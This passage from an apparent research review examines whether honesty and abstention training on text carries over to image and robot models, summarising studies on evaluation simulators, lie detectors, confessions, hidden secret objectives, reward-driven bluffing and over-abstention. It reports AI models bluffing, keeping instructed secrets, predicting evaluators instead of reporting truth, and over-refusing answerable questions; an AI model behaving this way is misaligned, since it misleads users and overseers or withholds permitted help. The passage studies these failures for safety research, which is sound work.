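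The critic can still fairly reply that a model that often misreads pictures should be less confident about all of them, as a short-sighted person without glasses should be. If its confidence stays at 95 percent while it is often wrong, it fails to account for its own limits. That is a serious fault, and better calibration would help, but it isn't dishonesty as defined here.

A disposition can also exist without showing, just as a fragile glass packed in foam doesn't break when dropped. Later training on images might suppress a model's tendency to abstain without removing it, and a robot may have no output that expresses abstention.

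### What text training leaves open

The third premise, that failure on pictures reveals a habit tied to text, has some support from theory. Friedl and colleagues imagine a model trained on a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model could learn either to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would conclude, since both strategies earn full reward in training. The two strategies give different answers later, when the model sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

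The researchers call a model of the second kind an evaluation simulator. They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable models may produce a simulator instead of an honest model. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the model can learn to predict them, every fully capable model becomes a simulator. Random labelling errors do less harm, because a model can't learn to reproduce them.

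The proof rests on a more general result that also applies to abstention. Whenever two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that favours neither may produce a model with the wrong one. "Abstain when the evidence is missing" and "abstain when the wording resembles the unanswerable examples" could be two such goals. If they agree on every text example, further training on similar text will not distinguish them, but photographs might.

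However, the result shows only that the wrong outcome is possible, not how likely it is. Real training methods probably favor rules that a neural network learns more easily. A general rule for missing evidence may be easier to learn than a long list of verbal cues, and the shared backbone could then apply it to pictures. The theorem also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same set of variables, which may not hold for a network's internal representations.

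The third premise is therefore too strong. Transfer could fail because the model learned abstention as a habit tied to text, but poor perception or later training that suppressed abstention would also explain the failure.

### The failure that would count against honesty training

Failed transfer would count against honesty training if the model detected that an image lacked the information needed to answer a question and answered anyway. To establish this, researchers would have to show that the text-trained model reliably abstains on text, recognises what the image lacks, and still states an answer as fact. VLMs often correctly judge that a question is unanswerable, then answer it when asked directly. But those models had not first gone through text-only honesty training, so their behaviour shows the problem such training should solve without showing that the training fails.

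Showing what a model believes is difficult. Cooney, Africa and Irving point out in *Did you lie?* that a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It may instead have changed its belief or learned the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave, and for most found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. A study of photographs should likewise provide evidence of what the model believes before concluding that it lied.

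A probe or other lie detector would not be enough on its own. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on some kinds of lie and tested them on others. On those other kinds, the detectors barely did better than models that had only been prompted, so a detector trained on text could easily fail on images.

Another check is to ask the model for a separate account after it answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write such an account, including any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the account only for honesty, and nothing in the account affects the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average, a figure that depends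 partly on how often it misbehaved. Most missed confessions came from confusion, as when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Confessions could therefore expose only gaps that a model noticed and ignored. OpenAI used little computation and data, and calls the work a proof of concept.

### From admitting mistakes to revealing hidden goals

Within text, honesty training can change behaviour in situations very different from its examples. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and then tested whether it would reveal a secret objective. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned the model on both the answer and the honest reply in these 770 examples,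 so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.

The test consisted of four tasks with 20 to 150 turns each. In one, the model booked travel for conference visitors under instructions to use only American Airlines, despite much higher prices, and to keep this secret. When the researchers later asked about hidden objectives, the original model never admitted to one. The trained model almost always did, with an F1 score of 0.98, and falsely confessed in at most 1 percent of the runs without a secret. Follow-up questions recovered 28 to 100 percent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

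Two variations help explain the result. In the first, the researchers trained only the admissions and not the false answers, and the model revealed no details of its objectives on any task. The second used hard questions that GPT-4.1 consistently got wrong. Training the model to admit these errors, when it believed its answers were right, largely removed the effect. Training it to report what it believed, even though this was false, restored much of the effect. Honesty therefore seemed to generalize better when the training matched the model's beliefs than when it matched the facts. If the same holds for abstention, using labels from text for questions about pictures could do harm.

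Li and colleagues list several limits. The pressure to keep the secret came only from instructions and may have been weak. The trained model also became less obedient in general, which may explain part of its candour. It followed system instructions over conflicting user requests 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. The objectives were written in the prompt, so the results may not apply to goals a model acquires in training. The method also works only if the model can put its objective into words.

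The fact that the objective was written matters most for transfer to pictures, because the model only had to report something it had read. A model looking at a photograph first has to detect that something is missing. The study is good evidence that a willingness to be candid can generalize, but it provides no evidence about detection.

Some gains in honesty may also come from the style or values of the training text. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied Qwen models that avoid politically sensitive topics and found that ordinary chat examples also produced high honesty scores. The effect nearly vanished when DeepSeek, another Chinese model, wrote the replies.

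### When rewards teach bluffing

Reinforcement learning can also make an honest model bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when this happens. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. It can also answer "correct", which the reward pays for without any check. On a buggy function, "correct" is a bluff that always earns $b$, while an honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate at finding a valid input. Training should then favour honesty when

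$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

One of the coding models had a success rate of 0.735, so the reward for the honest answer had to be more than 1.36 times the reward for the bluff.

The researchers tested the rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1. At ratios slightly below 1, a model could still recover if its honest attempts improved before they became too rare. On one set of logic puzzles, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 became less honest, then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. When they rewarded honest attempts at random, at the same average rate, every run below the threshold collapsed, because the reward no longer favoured better attempts.

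Rewarding the honest answer too heavily also did damage. At a ratio of 3, two coding models recognized only 45 and 52 percent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. They had learned to call working code buggy, which is as unhelpful as declining questions they can answer.

In the mathematics task, the safe option was "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, abstention earned 0 and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$. On average, answering pays only if

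$$\lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The model was right 70.1 percent of the time, so the limit was about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it ended up answering at most 3 percent of the problems, although it could have solved most of them.

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined ten models that had learned to bluff on the logic puzzles. A probe fitted before the training still ranked true cases above false ones, with an AUROC of 92 to 99 percent. They conclude that the models still represented the truth but had stopped reporting it. This kind of failure would count against honesty training on pictures. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the false cases had also moved towards the probe's "true" side. At its original cut-off, the probe misclassified 55 to 98 percent of them, so the models' internal assessment may have changed as well.

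The experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many settings had only one run. But the basic comparison is simple enough to apply elsewhere, and OpenAI uses a similar one for confessions. If the judge accepts a false confession half the time, an honest one gets more reward as long as the judge can verify it more than half the time. For pictures, the danger is rewarding fluent descriptions without checking them against the image, since a model could then get more reward by inventing details than by admitting it can't see them.

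### Recovering honesty after fine-tuning

If later training on pictures does suppress abstention, it may be possible to restore it. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the equivalent problem in text. After fine-tuning on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct guessed more often on unanswerable questions, but sixty training steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of its honesty score. A probe trained on the original model could also still separate answerable from unanswerable questions in the fine-tuned one. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the model's expression of uncertainty but not its knowledge of its limits.

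Their own remedy identifies the neurons that matter for honesty but not for the new task, restores the earlier weights of those that fine-tuning changed most, and adjusts them to work with the rest of the network. It needs only 256 examples. The table compares it with other methods. The gap is recall minus over-abstention. The F1 and gap columns are averages over five sets of questions, calculated from the published results. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

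| Method | F1 | Gap | HotpotQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on HotpotQA | 52.0 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed into that fine-tuning | 63.7 | 5.7 | 29.2 |
| R-Tuning afterwards | 70.6 | 33.4 | 27.1 |
| Restored neurons | 72.8 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

R-Tuning raised F1 by almost 19 points but the gap by only about 2, so most of the apparent recovery came from abstaining more on all questions. This may also partly explain the quick recovery after 60 steps. Restoring neurons, by contrast, made the model more selective with little loss of accuracy, but the researchers put the recovery at about a third of the lost honesty.

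The probe result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. The probe questions came from FalseQA, a dataset of questions with false premises, so the probe may detect faulty questions without showing that the model knows which facts it lacks. The study used only text. If its conclusion extends to VLMs, a model that fails to abstain on images might need only a little further training to do so, which would suggest that the disposition to abstain had survived.

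### Consequences for testing and training

Developers should test abstention separately for every kind of input and output that a model uses. Even if honesty training works well, a text score can't show whether the model notices what is missing from a photograph or a recording. Plans and movements also need their own tests, because robot policies trained to hold still for empty instructions did not do so for impossible ones. Averaging the results would hide the problem, since a model with a gap of 70 points on text and 10 on photographs would have an average gap of 40.

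Until someone shows that text training is enough, training should include unanswerable examples in each modality, alongside answerable ones that look similar. This removes some of the ambiguity that Friedl and colleagues describe, because a model can't get full reward by relying on wording when the same question is answerable from one photograph and not from another. Some ambiguity will remain because the examples will never cover every kind of gap. The labels should come from testing the model on the same form of input, so that they match what it can answer.

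Penalties in mixed training also need to be checked separately. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of text questions and 50 percent of picture questions correctly. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1.5, and an abstention scores 0. Answering then averages $0.7 - 0.3 \times 1.5 = 0.25$ points for text and $0.5 - 0.5 \times 1.5 = -0.25$ for pictures. Unless the model quickly learns which pictures it can read, this reward could teach it to decline all picture questions, including the half it would have answered correctly. Its abstention recall on pictures would then be perfect, and only a count of over-abstention would show that it had stopped answering questions about them.
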